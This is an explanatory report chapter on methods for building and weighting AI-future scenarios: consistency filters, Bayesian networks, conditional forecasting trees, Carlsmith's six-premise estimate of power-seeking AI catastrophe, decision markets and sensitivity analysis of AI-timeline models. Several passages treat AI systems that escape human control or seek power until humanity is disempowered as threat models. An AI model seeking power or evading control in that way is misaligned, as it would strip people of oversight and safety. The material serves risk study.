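Take three parameters: US–China rivalry, a serious AI incident and a binding agreement. The scores are invented.

| State | Effect on agreement | Effect on rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| High rivalry | yes −2, no +2 | |
| Low rivalry | yes +1, no −1 | |
| Incident | yes +3, no −3 | 0 |
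| No incident | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement | | high −2, low +2 |
| No agreement | | high +1, low −1 |

Nothing in the example affects whether an incident happens, so both states of that parameter are always acceptable. Only the other two parameters need checking in each of the eight futures.

| Incident | Rivalry | Agreement | Scores for agreement (yes, no) | Scores for rivalry (high, low) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
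| No | High | No | −2, +2 | +1, −1 | Consistent |
| No | High | Yes | −2, +2 | −2, +2 | Fails by 4 |
| No | Low | Yes | +1, −1 | −2, +2 | Consistent |
| No | Low | No | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | Fails by 2 |
| Yes | High | No | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | Fails by 2 |
| Yes | High | Yes | +1, −1 | −2, +2 | Fails by 4 |
| Yes | Low | Yes | +4, −4 | −2, +2 | Consistent |
| Yes | Low | No | +4, −4 | +1, −1 | Fails by 8 |

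If no incident occurs, two futures are consistent: high rivalry with no agreement, and low rivalry with an agreement. Each sustains itself, because high rivalry prevents the agreement that would reduce it, and an agreement keeps rivalry low. If an incident occurs, only low rivalry with an agreement is consistent.

The size of a failure is the largest gap between the score of a state in the scenario and that of a higher-scoring alternative. For example, in the scenario with an incident, high rivalry and no agreement, "no agreement" scores −1 (2 from rivalry minus 3 from the incident) and "agreement" scores +1, so the scenario fails by two points.

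Weimer-Jehle also describes a way to move from an inconsistent scenario towards a consistent one, by switching each failing parameter to its highest-scoring state and checking again. Starting from that same future, the governments first sign an agreement, and then the agreement lowers the rivalry:

incident, high rivalry, no agreement → incident, high rivalry, agreement → incident, low rivalry, agreement

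The procedure can loop forever. If there is no incident and a planner starts from high rivalry with an agreement, both parameters have to switch, which gives low rivalry without an agreement. Both then have to switch back. Changing one parameter at a time avoids the loop here, and Weimer-Jehle notes that the choice of switching rule never affects which scenarios are consistent.

The method can drastically cut a list of combinations. In Weimer-Jehle's own illustration, five people influence one another's opinions on a public question, and each can agree, disagree or be indifferent. Only two of the 243 possible combinations are consistent.

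### Surprising futures that a filter removes

The main risk of any consistency filter is that it deletes futures that could happen. In the worked example, high rivalry never coexists with an agreement. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union signed several arms control treaties while they were rivals. An analyst in 1960 who used scores like these would have deleted that future.

Timing causes some of these errors. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes the method as a way to identify possible *stable* futures, but the world may not be stable on the date a scenario describes. A serious incident in late 2029 might eventually bring rival governments together, but they could still be rivals without an agreement in 2030. A planner with a 2030 horizon would then face a future that the filter had removed.

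A small error in a score can also change which futures are consistent. If the incident's effect on the agreement were 2 instead of 3, "agreement" and "no agreement" would tie at zero, and the future with an incident, high rivalry and no agreement would be consistent. The 3 may be too high, because there is little evidence that incidents lead to binding international agreements. Rivals might also be more likely to blame each other for an incident, but these scores, like those in an influence matrix, can't make the incident's effect depend on the level of rivalry.

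In morphological analysis, one wrong exclusion can remove a whole class of futures. *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis* (Johansen, 2018) describes scenarios for Norwegian defence planning, an application that also influenced the Centre's choice of method. Four parameters (who threatens Norway, with what goal, by what method and with what means) gave 768 combinations. The planners checked 176 pairs of values for consistency, which left 12 combinations, and grouped these into six classes, from strategic attack to crime.

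One pair they excluded was a state taking military control of all of Norway. They judged that only Russia might have a motive and that it lacked the military capacity, then and for the foreseeable future. Because overthrowing the government would require full control of the territory, excluding this pair also removed every scenario with regime change as the goal. The judgement about Russia may well have been correct, but the exclusion removed the most extreme war on the list, and Johansen recommends morphological analysis partly because ordinary scenario methods tend to miss rare and extreme events such as wars. He advises testing how different judgements about the pairs would change the result.

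Planners can also exclude too much by counting the same constraint twice. Ritchey warns that people new to the method look for an incompatibility between every pair of parameters. If two parameters constrain each other only through a third, adding a direct exclusion between them can remove possible futures.

### Recording deletions

A planner can set excluded futures aside instead of deleting them. For the Centre's grid, a spreadsheet with 512 rows, one for each future, and a column for each rule would be enough. Each row would show which rules exclude that future, and switching off a rule would bring back the futures that only it had excluded.

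Each rule also needs a written reason, the name of whoever proposed it, the date, and an observation that would lead the team to reconsider it. Ritchey insists that a group write down its reasons during the session, because people soon forget or confuse them. The table shows a possible record for the Centre's rules. The reasons are the Centre's, except for the assumption about the front-runner's nationality, and the last column is only a suggestion.

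| Excluded combination | Reason | Futures restored by dropping the rule | Reconsider if |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automated R&D, no scalable alignment | Alignment matters less | 42 | A misaligned system does serious harm before AI research is automated |
| Front-runner, narrow US lead, no agreement | Contradiction, if the front-runner is American | 30 | A Chinese developer takes a clear lead |
| Open-weight models, inadequate guardrails | Meant to keep the misuse cases, but coded the wrong way round | 70 | Now, to correct the coding |
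| Escalating rivalry, no automated R&D | AI would not be a high enough security priority | 42 | Both governments start very large AI projects before research is automated |

Of the 302 futures that the Centre's rules exclude, 184 break just one rule, so the planner can recover them by dropping rules one at a time. The other 118 break at least two, and the planner would have to drop those rules together to recover them.

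Ritchey also lets a group use more than two grades, so it can mark a pair as "possible, but unlikely or far-fetched" or flag it as a wild card. With cross-impact balance, the planner can record how many points each future fails by and reconsider the near misses. In the worked example, two futures fail by only two points. In one, an incident leaves high rivalry and no agreement. In the other, rivalry is low and nobody has made the effort to sign an agreement. Neither is hard to imagine, and a planner with room for one more scenario could reasonably write up either.

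## Putting probabilities on the branches

A set of scenarios without probabilities doesn't distinguish likely futures from remote ones, so planners who want to say which futures deserve more preparation have to add the probabilities themselves. A causal graph makes this easier because it shows which probabilities depend on which others.

### Whether to add them at all

Neither the Government Office for Science nor the Centre for Future Generations put probabilities on its scenarios, and the purpose of the scenarios largely explains why. The British office designed its scenarios for testing policies, and a ministry learns something useful if its plan fails in Take-Off, however likely that scenario is. The Centre chose its five partly as "thought-provoking, diverse jumping-off points" for planning. Özcan and colleagues wrote them for decisions under "deep uncertainty", which usually means that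 experts can't agree on the probabilities or even on how the system works. Probabilities could also do harm, since an official who reads that a scenario has a 5 percent chance may skip it.

Assigning probabilities to whole scenarios is also technically difficult. A finished scenario contains so much detail that the chance of all of it coming true is close to zero, and five scenarios don't cover everything that could happen. The British scenarios also leave out British policy, so a probability for one of them would be the probability of a world in which Britain does nothing. It makes more sense to assign probabilities to the states of single parameters and combine them using the graph.

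The case for assigning probabilities is that people who decline to state them still act on them. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, observes that we often act on bets about the future even when nobody has made a forecast. He also prefers rough numbers to phrases such as "significant risk" because they make disagreement more productive. Suppose a government can afford one of two programmes. One would save £10 billion in Take-Off and nothing otherwise, and the other would save £1 billion in every future except Take-Off. The first is the better buy if the chance of Take-Off is more than one in eleven, or about 9 percent. The government doesn't need a precise forecast, but to choose sensibly it needs a view on whether the chance is above or below that threshold. Someone who only wants to find the weak points in a plan doesn't need that view.

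### A tree with three forks

Take a short version of the chain that starts with Taiwan's chips, with three yes-or-no parameters and invented probabilities:

- A chip disruption has a probability of 0.1.
- Automated AI R&D follows with a probability of 0.3 after a disruption and 0.6 otherwise.
- A severe loss-of-control event, in which AI systems escape human control and do great damage, follows with a probability of 0.1 if R&D is automated and 0.01 if it isn't.

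These five numbers and two arrows make a small *Bayesian network*. Each parameter has a table with the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the parameters that point to it. To find the overall risk, the planner multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds up the results.

| Chip disruption | R&D automated | Chance of this path | Chance of loss of control on it | Contribution to the risk |
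|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3 percent | 10 percent | 0.30 percent |
| Yes | No | 7 percent | 1 percent | 0.07 percent |
| No | Yes | 54 percent | 10 percent | 5.40 percent |
| No | No | 36 percent | 1 percent | 0.36 percent |

The total is 6.13 percent. The path with plentiful chips and automated research contributes 5.4 percentage points, so a planner who counted only that path would underestimate the total.

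An ordinary tree with three forks needs seven numbers, because the chance of losing control could differ on each of the four paths. The network needs only five, because it has no arrow from the disruption to the loss of control. The saving grows quickly with the number of parameters. For the Centre's nine core parameters, an ordinary tree needs 511 numbers, while a network in which no parameter has more than two direct causes needs at most 31.

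Leaving out an arrow is justified only if the influence it would represent is absent. Suppose a chip disruption also sets off an arms race, and companies that then automate their research cut so many corners that the chance of losing control is 0.2 instead of 0.1. The overall risk rises only slightly, from 6.1 to 6.4 percent. But in the original network, a disruption lowered the risk from 6.4 to 3.7 percent, and now it raises the risk from 6.4 to 6.7 percent. Two planners could therefore roughly agree on the overall risk but disagree about whether a disruption raises or lowers it.

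### Which parameter is worth knowing about

Suppose a planner using the original numbers could learn in advance how one of the first two parameters will turn out. One way to compare them is to ask how much each answer would reduce the variance of the outcome, counting a loss of control as 1 and its absence as 0. If the parameter has probability p of being "yes", and the risk is r₁ when it is "yes" and r₀ when it is "no", the expected reduction is

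p(1 − p) × (r₁ − r₀)²

For automated R&D this is 0.57 × 0.43 × (0.10 − 0.01)², or about 0.00199. For the chip disruption it is 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.037 − 0.064)², or about 0.000066. Learning about automation is therefore about 30 times as informative.

Most of the gap arises because a disruption changes the chance of automation by only 30 percentage points. A disruption therefore changes the risk by only 0.3 times as much as automation does, and because variance depends on the square of the effect, this accounts for a factor of 11. The remaining factor of 2.7 comes from how uncertain each parameter is. The chance of automation is close to 50 percent, while a disruption probably won't happen, so learning whether it will usually confirms what the planner expected. When one parameter affects the outcome only through another, it can never be the more informative of the two by this measure. Even learning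 whether automation will happen removes only 3.5 percent of the variance, because a loss of control is unlikely either way.

Limiting chips may still be the better way to reduce the risk. Suppose the arrows are causal and a government can limit compute so strictly that AI research slows as much as it would after a disruption. The risk then falls from 6.1 to 3.7 percent. If the government's only direct way to discourage automated research is a voluntary agreement that makes it 5 percentage points less likely, the risk falls by less than half a percentage point. The disruption scored badly on information partly because it was unlikely to happen by itself, but that doesn't matter if the government can restrict the supply of chips deliberately.

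The farther parameter can also give an earlier warning. Everyone would notice a blockade of Taiwan in 2027, perhaps years before anyone could tell whether AI research would be automated by 2030. The chance of automation would then fall from 57 to 30 percent, and a government could reschedule its preparations. News that research has been automated changes the estimate of risk much more, but it might arrive too late for the government to build anything new. The variance doesn't account for timing, so a planner deciding what to monitor should also write down what the government would do differently after each piece of news and by when it would need to know.

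### The conditional trees study

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out which future events would be most informative about the risk from AI. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports its interviews with three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk, whom the institute found through its funders and contacts. Thirteen of the experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 above 10 percent. The study counted a fall in the world population below 5,000 as extinction.

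Each interview lasted about an hour. After giving a probability of extinction, the interviewee named an event that had at least a 10 percent chance of happening by a certain year, usually 2030, and would change the estimate a lot. The interviewer asked what the estimate would be if the event occurred, then repeated the exercise for two later years, usually 2050 and 2070. Interviewees could win $1,000 for one of the best questions. Staff then turned the events into 75 questions with thresholds and dates.

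Eight superforecasters, all of whom put the risk below 1 percent, spent about a minute on each question to help narrow the list, and later around 20 minutes on each question in the main survey. Eleven experts each answered a random few of the same questions, so each question had only four to six expert answers.

McCaslin and colleagues measured how much of a person's uncertainty about extinction the answer to a question would remove on average. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which for a probability p is

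H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is zero when the person is certain and highest at 50 percent. If U is extinction and c is the event in the question, the score is

1 − [P(c) × H(P(U | c)) + P(not c) × H(P(U | not c))] / H(P(U))

In the three-fork example, automated R&D would score about 9 percent and the chip disruption about 0.3 percent, about the same ratio as before. The table lists the average scores for some of the study's questions.

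| Event | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people, and the response doesn't noticeably reduce the risk of a repeat | 2050 | 6.34 percent | Not asked |
| AI systems stop many people from voting, moving freely, using their money or similar | 2030 | 3.55 percent | 1.26 percent |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68 percent | 0.64 percent |
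| Developers shut down a costly AI system because it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59 percent | 3.00 percent |
| Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and fairly cheap | 2030 | 1.37 percent | 0.18 percent |
| High spending on compute, with alignment very hard and too little political attention to safety | 2070 | 0.54 percent | 10.19 percent |
| No aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists | 2070 | 0.37 percent | 14.71 percent |
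| An AI arms race with no clear leader | 2030 | 0.26 percent | 0.37 percent |

The superforecasters learned most from events in which AI had already done serious harm. The experts learned from such events too, but learned more from whether anyone had managed to align advanced AI. Part of this disagreement may come from the wording of the question about aligned AGI, which resolves as "yes" if no AGI exists. That may be why the superforecasters lowered their estimate of extinction on a "yes". Neither group learned much from the arms race question, although many AI scenarios feature arms races. Meeting either of two conditions, one about rival governments and one about private investment, was enough for a "yes", so the question is a poor test of whether rivalry between governments matters.

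The experts' answers fit the pattern in the three-fork example. Their average score was 5.9 percent for questions about 2050 to 2070 and 0.63 percent for questions about 2030. The superforecasters' averages hardly differed. But a government can't wait until 2070 for a warning, so the experts' highest-scoring questions aren't the most useful ones to monitor.

For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Among questions about 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. This is encouraging, though popular questions are an easy standard to beat because nobody chose them to be informative about extinction. The experts didn't find the institute's selection of questions especially informative, although five colleagues who knew their views had chosen the questions on their behalf. The question the experts ranked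 second among those about 2030 had been drawn at random from the bottom half.

The ranking is fragile. One superforecaster gave a 0.5 percent chance that AI systems would stop many people from voting or moving freely by 2030, but would raise their estimate of the chance of extinction from 0.1 to 10 percent if it happened. That answer scored 25 percent and accounts for most of the group's average of 3.55 percent. After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference between any two questions within either group.

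Single scores also don't show how events combine, so seven of the superforecasters judged all sixteen combinations of four leading questions. Their worry would rise to 10.7 times its earlier level if all four bad events happened, and fall to 0.3 times if none did. Two of the seven had raised their overall estimates several-fold since the main survey, which lifted the average from 0.25 to 0.94 percent within a year. If someone gives an event a 20 percent chance, and extinction a 10 percent chance if that event happens, their overall estimate must be at least 2 percent. Many of the forecasters' first answers broke this rule, so planners who ask for conditional probabilities should check that the answers follow it.

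### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith examines a single branch in detail in his report. He estimates how likely power-seeking AI systems are to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He divides the route to that outcome into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build very capable AI systems that make plans and understand the value of power | 65 percent |
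| There are strong incentives to build them | 80 percent |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40 percent |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65 percent |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40 percent |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95 percent |

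Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises gives about 5 percent. He calls his numbers unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent with his mood. In May 2022, about a year after publishing the report, he raised his estimate to over 10 percent.

Splitting the estimate into premises lets readers revise parts of it separately. AI has advanced quickly since 2021, and a reader who now gives each of the first two premises 95 percent would get 8.9 percent overall without changing their mind about alignment.

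The main objection to such estimates is what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the "multiple stage fallacy". He argues that people who multiply the probabilities of many stages usually get a number that is too low. In the discussion under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a reader with a higher estimate than Carlsmith's guessed that this fallacy explained their disagreement. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agreed that the risk was at least 5 percent but thought that figure much too low.

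People who multiply probabilities across stages can underestimate the outcome if they are reluctant to call any stage more than 90 percent likely, because six stages then give at most 53 percent and ten give at most 35. They can also underestimate it by forgetting that it can come about in other ways. Carlsmith accepts that catastrophes could happen without all six premises being true, and would add a percentage point or two for those cases.

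The more serious mistake is estimating each stage without imagining that the earlier ones have really happened. Suppose you think two pictures of the world are equally plausible. In the more dangerous one, each of six stages has a 90 percent chance, and in the other, each has a 30 percent chance. Every stage then looks 60 percent likely, and multiplying six of those gives 4.7 percent. But if the first stage happens, the dangerous picture becomes more plausible, so the chance of the second stage rises to 75 percent. The third rises to 84, the fourth to 88, and the last two to about 90. Multiplying these gives 27 percent, nearly six times as much.

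The multiplication was correct both times, so the error came from the numbers people put into it. Carlsmith adds that an estimate with few stages, or just one, can hide how many things have to happen, and that biases in one method don't show that another is better. He tried a version with three premises (65, 35 and 20 percent) and again got about 5 percent. This is a weak check because he chose the numbers to agree with his first set, and he himself doubts that it removes much of the bias.

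The bias can also run the other way. If someone lists six things that must go right for humanity to keep control and gives each 90 percent, the implied chance of failure is 47 percent. It is therefore worth estimating in both directions, ideally with different people, and checking where the results disagree. For the later stages, it helps to describe the situation before asking for a number. "Companies have deployed these systems despite years of warnings, and the damage has passed a trillion dollars" is easier to reason from than "given premises one to four".

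### What a conditional forecast doesn't answer

In the conditional trees study, the experts would be about twice as worried about extinction if AI systems stopped many people from voting or moving freely. Will Aldred questioned this in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. Such an event would suggest that AI is more dangerous than people had thought, but it might also reduce the risk by frightening governments into acting. McCaslin and colleagues didn't require the links in their trees to be causal, so the experts' answers describe what they would believe after seeing the event, not what the event would cause.

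Policies raise the same problem, because governments tend to act when they are worried. Suppose AI is equally likely to be very dangerous or less dangerous, and that a treaty would halve the risk of losing control in either case:

| | Chance that governments sign | Risk without a treaty | Risk with a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is very dangerous | 80 percent | 10 percent | 5 percent |
| AI is less dangerous | 20 percent | 2 percent | 1 percent |

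AI is usually very dangerous in futures with a treaty, and the risk in those futures is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 percent. In futures without a treaty, the risk is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 percent. A perfect forecaster would therefore expect more risk if governments sign, even though signing cuts the average risk from 6 to 3 percent. For the same reason, the superforecasters' low score for a question about restrictions on compute (0.13 percent) doesn't mean such restrictions would fail.

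People have argued about this problem for years in connection with *decision markets*. In an ordinary prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price works roughly as a probability. A conditional market returns everyone's money unless a condition is met, such as the signing of a treaty. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) defines a decision market as a set of conditional markets, one for each possible action, plus a rule for choosing among the actions by their forecasts. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed governing this way, which he calls "futarchy".

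The blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that the prices don't isolate the effect of a decision. If the US president declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, traders would expect a higher risk of nuclear war, partly because the zone itself is dangerous and partly because declaring it would suggest the president was inclined to do other dangerous things. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* had already made the point with a toy example in which who ruled North Korea affected both an American election and the chance of a nuclear attack.

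Hanson replies in *Decision Conditional Prices Reflect Causal Chances* that traders, unlike simple statistical models, will use whatever they know about causes. In the treaty example, traders who knew how dangerous AI was would compare 5 percent with 10, or 1 with 2, and favor the treaty either way. Prices mislead when the government knows something that traders don't. Hanson proposes making the time of the decision clear and letting officials and their associates trade beforehand, so that the price includes what they know. This would fix the treaty example in principle, but much of what a government knows about dangerous AI may be secret, and officials could hardly bet on it.

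Letting the market decide would keep the government's private knowledge from mattering, but traders may still pay more for a worse option. Dynomight illustrates this with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B has a 59 percent chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. The coin with the higher price gets tossed, and bets on the other are refunded. A is the better choice, but a trader may pay more for B because, if B always lands tails, other traders may find out and push its price down, which gets the trader a refund. One commenter replied that this works only while the trader's own bid doesn't decide which coin gets tossed, so the market could misprice options it is going to reject and still pick the best one. But *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result by Othman and Sandholm that in some decision markets a fully informed trader with no stake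 in the decision can profit by making a worse option win.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that a market that decides policy can create the misleading correlation. Imagine a proposal for an expensive bronze bull in Times Square. If traders believe the market would approve such waste only when the economy is strong, they will treat approval as a sign of a strong economy. They will then value contracts that pay out after approval more highly, and the market will approve the bull. The example shows that a market could approve a harmful policy, but not how often traders would share such a belief. There is little real-world evidence. Ford employees bet on how customers would rate new car features if the company tested them. They overpriced the unpopular features, perhaps because they assumed Ford would test only promising ideas. However, Ford may have refunded some of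 those bets, which would also explain the high prices.

Choosing by lottery removes the problem, because a random choice carries no information. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a market where traders bet on whether scientific results would hold up if somebody repeated the study. Its simplest rule gives every study a 5 percent chance of being repeated. Bets on the chosen studies pay 20 times the normal amount, so a trader's expected reward is the same as if every study were repeated.

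To use this method for policy, a government must give every option some chance of being chosen, even those the market expects to be worse. It can make that chance small, but *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that the payouts then vary wildly and the organiser could lose a great deal. If the payouts are not made larger, a small chance of random selection invites manipulation. In an example from *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, the government decides 1 percent of cases by tossing a coin and settles bets only in those cases. Otherwise, it usually follows the price. A rich contractor can then keep its own price high and win about 79 percent of the time, while risking its money only 0.5 percent of the time.

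Nobody will decide at random whether to sign an AI treaty, let alone whether to blockade Taiwan, but a planner can still ask forecasters better questions. For example, the planner can ask how large the risk would be with and without the treaty, first if AI turned out to be very dangerous and then if it didn't. Averaging the answers across the two cases gives the effect of signing, as it did for incidents and regulation.

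Another option is to estimate a policy's effect directly, as Larsen and Dean did when they estimated how long their cap on research compute would delay an intelligence explosion. That is the number a government needs, but it is harder to check than an ordinary forecast because it depends on when the explosion would happen with the cap and when it would happen without it, and at most one of those dates can be observed.

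## Finding which inputs drive a simulation model

A probability table in a Bayesian network covers a few states, such as "research automated" and "research not automated". A simulation model uses equations instead of tables, for quantities that can take any value, such as the speed of research in a given month. Upstream parameters become *inputs*, whose values the modeller has to supply, and downstream ones become *outputs*, which a computer calculates. The model can include loops because the computer moves forward in small time steps, as in a dated causal graph. A planner can measure how much an input matters by changing it and seeing how much the output changes.

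Some of the most widely discussed models of automated AI R&D come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. The group released its AI Futures Model in December 2025 and revised its forecasts several times in 2026.

### Three inputs and a date

The group also has a much simpler model, which fits on one line. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, use it to estimate when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is an AI good enough at coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The model depends on *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. The wait in months is then

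T = d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

where u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at which an Automated Coder exists, and d is the doubling time in months. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were 2 for u, 20 for U and 5 months for d. Getting from 2 to 20 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder around May 2028.

Today's uplift is hard to estimate. A METR study put it between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an April 2026 survey, up from a median of 1.25 seven months earlier. Taken at face value, these surveys imply a doubling time of two months. The AI Futures Project lengthens this to about 3.5 months because the later survey concerned an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues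 who thought growth was slower.

The table shows what happens to the 21 months when one of his estimates changes and the other two stay fixed.

| Input changed | New value | Wait for an Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Today's uplift | 1.2 | 33 months |
| Today's uplift | 4 | 13 months |
| Doubling time | 3.5 months | 15 months |
| Uplift needed | 32 | 25 months |

*One-at-a-time* sensitivity analysis suggests that measuring today's uplift better would help more than arguing further about how much uplift an Automated Coder needs.

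### Closing the loop

The full AI Futures Model adds feedback. It tracks *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software, and turns it into a score on Epoch AI's capability index:

score = a + b × log(effective compute)

The group sets a and b so that the score was 161 in August 2026 and rising by 15 points a year. A higher score means that AI can do more of the coding and has better *research taste*, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Both speed up software research, and better software raises effective compute:

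capability → automated coding and better research taste → faster software progress → more effective compute → capability

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, writes a loop of this kind as a single equation and calibrates it to a worked example from the AI Futures Project:

rate of progress = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

Here F is capability, which runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1, where AI outperforms top experts at virtually everything. K is the company's compute, and x is the share of it that goes to capability research. The feedback comes from φ(F), the research productivity of a model with capability F. In the baseline, half the compute goes to capability research, compute doubles every six months, ε is 0.5, and φ is ten times as high at F = 1 as at F = 0. Capability then takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1.

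If the company gave research a quarter of its compute instead of half, the 18 months would become about 22. The delay is modest because progress depends on the square root of research compute, and because compute keeps growing. Removing the feedback has a larger effect. Holding φ at its starting value, instead of letting it rise by a constant percentage with each step in capability, stretches the 18 months to about 30.

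Gan built the model to determine whether extra compute for safety research should come from customers or from capability research. The initial chance of catastrophe strongly affects the chance that remains after safety work. Early safety work using compute taken from customers reduces a 75 percent chance to 51 percent, and a 25 percent chance to 14 percent. But the initial chance doesn't affect the threshold at which capability research becomes the better source of compute. That threshold depends on how much delay a cut to capability research causes, how much extra compute improves safety, and the value of the services that customers lose. So whether an input is important depends on which output the planner is considering.

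Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model applies this feedback loop to the whole economy. Effective compute determines which work tasks AI can do, and automating those tasks raises economic output. Part of that output pays for more chips and research on hardware and software. GATE mainly projects investment and economic growth over time, whereas the AI Futures Model gives dates for AI milestones.

In a model like GATE, a lot depends on how well plentiful work of one kind can make up for a shortage of another. Take an economy with two equally important groups of tasks, and suppose (this is an illustration, not a GATE result) that AI makes one group 100 times as productive and leaves the other alone. Economists often combine such groups with the formula

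output = (½a^ρ + ½b^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where a and b are the amounts of each kind of work. As ρ approaches 0, output rises tenfold. With ρ at −1, which makes the groups harder to substitute, it doesn't quite double, because the work that AI can't do holds everything back. No benchmark of AI systems measures ρ, so a modeller could know exactly how capable AI will be and still be wrong about growth by a factor of five.

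### When changing one input at a time misleads

AI research needs both labour and compute for experiments. Suppose that whichever is scarcer sets the pace:

speed = min(labour, compute)

In a model where speed equals the smaller of two inputs, labour and compute, both inputs might start at 1. Doubling either one alone leaves the speed at 1, because the other still limits it. A modeller using one-at-a-time analysis would therefore conclude that neither input matters, even though doubling both doubles the speed. A modeller who started with both inputs at 2 and halved each in turn would reach the opposite conclusion, because either change halves the speed.

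*Variance-based* methods avoid this dependence on a starting point. The modeller gives each input a range of values with probabilities, and then asks what share of the output's variance would disappear, on average, if someone revealed the input's true value:

S = Var(E[output | input]) / Var(output)

This share is called a Sobol index, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. In the three-fork tree, learning whether AI research would be automated removed 3.5 percent of the variance in loss of control, and that figure was a Sobol index too.

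If labour and compute are each equally likely to be 1 or 2, the speed is 2 in a quarter of cases and 1 in the rest, with a variance of 0.1875. Learning the amount of labour moves the expected speed from 1.25 to either 1 or 1.5. Those two values have a variance of 0.0625, so labour has an index of one third. Compute has the same index. The remaining third is the *interaction*, the variation that neither input explains alone. A *total* Sobol index also counts an input's interactions, so it is two thirds for both. Before dropping an input from a model, the planner should check that its total index is close to zero, since an input with a low ordinary index can still matter in combination with others.

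The same method can be applied to the three-input model of coding automation by treating the two rival values already mentioned for each input as equally likely: 1.2 or 4 for today's uplift, 3.5 or 5 months for the doubling time, and 20 or 32 for the uplift needed. The eight combinations give waits from 9 to 36 months. Today's uplift accounts for 79 percent of the variance, the doubling time for 16 percent and the uplift needed for under 3 percent. Interactions between the inputs account for the rest, also under 3 percent, so one-at-a-time analysis gave the right ranking here.

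These percentages depend on the ranges as well as on the equation. If better surveys narrowed today's uplift to between 1.8 and 2.2, the doubling time would become the most important input, although nothing about AI had changed. The calculation also treats the inputs as independent, which is doubtful because someone who distrusts staff surveys would probably choose both a lower uplift today and a longer doubling time.

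### Scenario discovery

A planner may care less about the average wait than about one bad case, such as an Automated Coder arriving before a new law takes effect. In *scenario discovery*, a method that grew out of Lempert's work at RAND, the planner runs the model many times and marks every run in which that case occurs. An algorithm then looks for a simple rule about the inputs that captures most of the marked runs and few of the others. *Coverage* is the share of marked runs that the rule captures, and *density* is the share of captured runs that are marked.

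Suppose the law takes effect in 24 months. The Automated Coder arrives before then in five of the eight runs of the three-input model. The rule "today's uplift is 4" captures four runs, all of them among those five, so its density is 100 percent and its coverage is 80 percent. The rule "the doubling time is 3.5 months" also captures four runs, but only three are among the five, so its density is 75 percent and its coverage is 60 percent. The planner would write the scenario around the better rule and describe a world where AI already speeds up coding a great deal. In the one early-arrival run that this rule misses, uplift is low today, but the doubling time is short and the requirement is only 20, so the law comes too late even though AI seems to help very little at first.

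For a law that takes effect in 12 months, only two runs are marked, and both combine high uplift with a short doubling time. A different deadline therefore needs a different scenario. In morphological analysis, by contrast, the planner chooses which combinations of states to keep before considering what follows from them.

### The estimate that moved the forecast

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update changed little.

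The forecasts moved much further in the November update, which concerned a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it sooner than his colleagues did, gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that by 10 November all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed AI down. Their forecasts had become at least a year earlier in less than three months. The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

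The biggest cause was METR's assessment of Anthropic, published five days earlier. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. In the August model, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent, even with Kokotajlo's settings.

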